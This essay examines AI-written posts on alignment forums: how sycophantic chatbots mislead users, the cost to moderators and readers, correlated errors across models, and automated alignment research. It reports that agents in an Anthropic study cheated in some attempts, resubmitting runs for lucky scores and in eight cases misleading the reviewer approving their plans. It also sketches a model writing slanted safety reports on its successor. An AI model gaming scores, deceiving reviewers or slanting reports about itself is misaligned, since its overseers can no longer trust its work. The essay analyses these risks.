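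*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) explains that developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and that the models are very good at inferring from small clues what a particular person would like. So a chatbot will seem to be waking up if the user asks leading questions about consciousness, and will act like an enthusiastic research assistant if the user writes like a serious researcher, however good or bad the idea is.

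As a first test, eggsyntax recommends giving the work to a different LLM, in a session with no memory of earlier conversations, and asking for a critical assessment without revealing who wrote it. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They also shouldn't show the criticism to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* is more pessimistic about LLMs as judges, warning that they will call almost any coherent idea good, or attack everything if told to be brutal. Neither post measures how often a fresh LLM catches a false breakthrough. Authors could make the test more informative by also giving the LLM a respected paper and a post from LessWrong's rejected page. If all three get similar verdicts, the verdict on their own work means very little.

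The second test is to state a specific hypothesis, publish a prediction and run an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. A commenter objected that plenty of good science doesn't work this way, and preferred to ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has made the idea useful to other researchers. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had fooled themselves would assume any exception applied to them. The commenter's standard is better for alignment research, because a good conceptual essay would often fail the experimental test.

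A warning like this can also reach people without helping them. One newcomer half-decided that it didn't apply to them, because the AI had only organised their reasoning, and kept working with a sense of dread. The experts they wrote to never replied. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that people in this position need someone to tell them why they are wrong. That is true, but replying to eight people a day would take almost three hours at 20 minutes each.

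### Readers' time

The moderator who counted a dozen AI-written posts a day said that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes a day, or about a minute or less per post. Reading each one properly might take 12 minutes, or well over two hours a day. LessWrong's moderators have saved time by not reading most of these posts closely, so they can't know how many good ones they have rejected.

On the EA Forum, readers do more of the sorting. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed* is a complaint from a reader who tries to give new users a chance but finds 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them long, vaguely titled and AI-generated. Even reading the titles was tiring enough to make this reader want to leave. Another user replied that bad posts do little harm, because they get few votes and soon drop out of sight. But someone has to read a new post before votes can reflect its quality,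 and the readers most willing to do so lose the most time. These are individual complaints, and no one has measured how much time readers lose or how many have stopped reading newcomers' posts.

### Habits of thought and the range of topics

One LessWrong moderator thinks that more than three quarters of the site's users would be wrong to make LLMs a significant part of their writing process, and worries that this could damage their reasoning in the long run. A writer on the EA Forum reports that some researchers can no longer answer a question without consulting a chatbot. Both accounts are impressions, and people who already struggle to think through a question may rely on LLMs most.

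An exchange under *Raemon's Shortform* shows how the damage might occur. A commenter posted some thoughts on labelling AI text, then added a version by Claude Opus 4.6 and said they should have posted that instead, in a tenth of the time. Raemon found that the AI version had less content, and another reader lost interest while reading it. The commenter reread it and agreed. It had looked good enough at first glance that they forgot to criticise it as they would their own writing. Other people caught the problem here, but someone working alone with a chatbot might never notice it.

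The evidence about what researchers study is better, though neither study cited here was about alignment. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* describes a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5% and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Kusumegi and colleagues found, by contrast, that authors cited a wider range of work after adopting LLMs, though AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether the citations were appropriate. Both findings can be true, since researchers could cite more widely while studying fewer topics.

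### Text that future models learn from

Language models learn from public text, so a mistake a chatbot makes today could end up in its successors' training data. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong explanation of why some training method makes models honest, and fifty people post it. A later model may learn the explanation from those posts and repeat it more confidently. Alignment may be especially vulnerable because it is a small field, and fifty posts on a narrow question could outnumber everything people have written about it themselves.

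People have argued that this harm could occur, but nobody seems to have measured it for alignment posts. Developers also filter their data, and fifty posts are a tiny part of it. Labels could help with the filtering. LessWrong's blocks for AI text include the model's name in the page's code, so a developer could remove them automatically. Rejecting a post is less effective, because anyone can still copy it from the public page of rejected posts.

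Some LessWrong users already write with future models in mind. In the debate over the site's rules, one commenter put a paragraph about evading AI detectors into a simple letter-substitution cipher so that weaker LLMs would be less likely to pick it up.

### Shared errors

Readers have good reason to become more confident in a conclusion that several people reach separately, but much less reason if all of them asked the same model.

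Suppose you give a claim about AI training a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then read a post supporting it that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The post triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Three such independent posts would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if all three authors copied one model's answer, the second and third posts add no evidence. The odds are still 3 to 9, and a reader who counted the posts separately would be far too confident.

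Most real cases fall between these two. If *n* sources have errors that correlate at *ρ*, they are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions.

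| Test | How far the models erred together |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasts (Spiro) | Errors correlated at 0.77 on average |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | Errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme items counted for less |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |

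With an error correlation of 0.77, three posts based on three companies' models provide as much evidence as 1.18 independent posts. Together they would multiply the odds by about 3.7, whereas one post would multiply them by 3 and three independent posts by 27. People's errors also correlate, typically at 0.1 to 0.3 according to Spiro. At 0.2, three people's posts would multiply the odds by about 10.

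These figures probably exaggerate the difference between people and models. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing in common. The range for people also comes from other research. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. If the same fifth of the questions is too hard for both, the figure is 100%. But why the models fail together makes little difference to someone deciding how far to trust three agreeing posts.

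On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, and the best single model got 90.5%. Asking more models and going with the majority is therefore a poor way to check a claim. (The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.)

So far there is little sign that people have absorbed the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and detected no influence of LLMs on the crowd's forecasts. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and are presumably harder to influence than a newcomer who has spent weeks with one chatbot.

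Shared errors can also mislead readers even when each paper is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them. Suppose you began with a 10% chance that the model is safe, and after reading the papers you give the theory an 80% chance of being right. The papers make you nearly certain that the model is safe if the theory is right, but leave you at 10% if it is wrong, so overall you should be about 82% confident. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change that.

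### The case for letting in more AI-written work

Strict rules also keep out people with something to say. One EA Forum user, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, said they often had to choose between working an idea out with a chatbot and not posting it. Hostility to AI text had put them off posting and made them feel alienated from a community they had belonged to for about six years. The head of the team that runs the forum gave an example of a good post that such rules might block. An LLM had written it from a recording of two authors talking through their detailed thoughts on animal-welfare technology, and without the LLM the post might not exist.

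Second-language writers get discouraging advice too. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* tells them to use an LLM only to fix obvious typos, because readers on LessWrong mind broken English less than LLM prose. Following this advice may help get their posts read, but it means readers are judging these authors by their style instead of their ideas.

The argument that applies most directly to alignment is that safety research may have to be largely automated if AI systems improve much faster than people can study them. A critic of LessWrong's rules argued that they discourage people from trying to automate it, because those people have to produce good research with AI and then also persuade readers to look at something in the same category as slop. The critic thought the site should be willing to let LLM-written posts make up as much as 10% of the total to learn what they were worth. The critic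 also suggested that trusted users could have a kind of credit account, which they would lose if they kept posting bad AI text.

A moderator replied that current LLMs couldn't yet do alignment research alone, at least not cheaply enough for an expert's time checking it and writing it up to be a significant cost. If they ever could, the moderator said, everyone would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules. The moderator also thought it more than 80% likely that such work would come first from AI laboratories, which have no trouble getting readers. The critic answered that academics were already automating papers in other fields.

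### AI systems that do alignment research

Two 2026 Anthropic projects help test this reply. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

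The agents' methods didn't always work on other datasets and models. The researchers tried two of them on new datasets, and one failed on coding problems. When they tried another on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents work on ten known faults in small models. One was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, which the earlier study of whether a chatbot abandons correct answers would also measure. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The best methods closed part of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, from 26% for sycophancy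 to 96% for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts per fault while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The result is still impressive because the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

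The moderator was right that laboratories would be first to produce automated alignment results, but their lead may be short. The August agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding GPUs. Anthropic's researchers have released code for both projects. The agents that outpaced Gusev and Bernal Neira were also off-the-shelf, though they worked on optimization and physical science. Outsiders will probably soon have automated alignment results to post, if they don't already.

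It is less clear that this has changed the whole situation. In both projects, the agents had a score that showed whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge, and another version of their paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Much of what people post on the forums is conceptual essays, which are open-ended and hard to judge.

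The two sides disagree less about experiments than they seem to. LessWrong's labels apply only to wording, so someone whose agents find a better way to reduce sycophancy can post the result without a label if they explain it in their own words. Writing that explanation takes a day at most, and readers can run the code. The rule is a greater burden when an agent produces a good conceptual argument, because the poster has no score to point to, but readers also have the most reason then to want a person to have thought it through.

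In the August results on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. This didn't hurt their scores, since the variety of ideas wasn't correlated with performance. But if that approach has a flaw that the tests don't measure, nearly all of the methods will share it, and twenty forum posts reporting them would look like twenty independent confirmations.

### When the author is the kind of system under study

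An AI system that writes about whether AI systems are safe may itself be unreliable in the way the paper is about. Readers also have to consider whether the system wants a particular answer to be true of itself, a concern that doesn't arise in most fields.

Suppose a company asks a model to report on whether the model's successor is safe. A trustworthy model would write a favourable report 90% of the time if the successor were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't, so a favourable report would triple the odds that the successor is safe. A model that wanted the successor deployed regardless would write a favourable report 90% of the time in both cases, so its report would leave the odds unchanged. Because the two reports could be identical, a reader who thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely should multiply the odds by only 1.5. A reader who doesn't know that a model wrote the report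 can't make this correction.

Provenance matters even if the model has no hidden aims. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If a set of human papers has eight obvious errors and two subtle ones, 2.6 survive review on average. If a similar set of AI-written papers has half as many errors, but one is obvious and four are subtle, 3.7 survive. A reviewer's experience with human papers may therefore not carry over to AI-written ones.

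A second AI system helps as a reviewer only if it fails in different ways from the first. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it could have missed any trick it tends to overlook in its own work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that even counting the different providers behind a group of models can overstate how independent the models are.

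Provenance matters less when the evidence doesn't depend on the author's honesty, as with a machine-checked proof or an experiment that someone else has rerun. Otherwise, it helps to know which model wrote the text and what people asked it to do.

A user's prompts can matter more than the text the model produces. In 2026, Raemon began to hear from new users who said Claude had told them it urgently needed to talk to its creators. Raemon was fairly confident that this was role-play, but thought some future model might really mean it. Such a request is not very informative if the user has spent an hour discussing existential questions about AI. Raemon would take it seriously if the user had only asked for help building a web app and the model brought it up unprompted. The message might be the same in both cases, so a reader would need the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.
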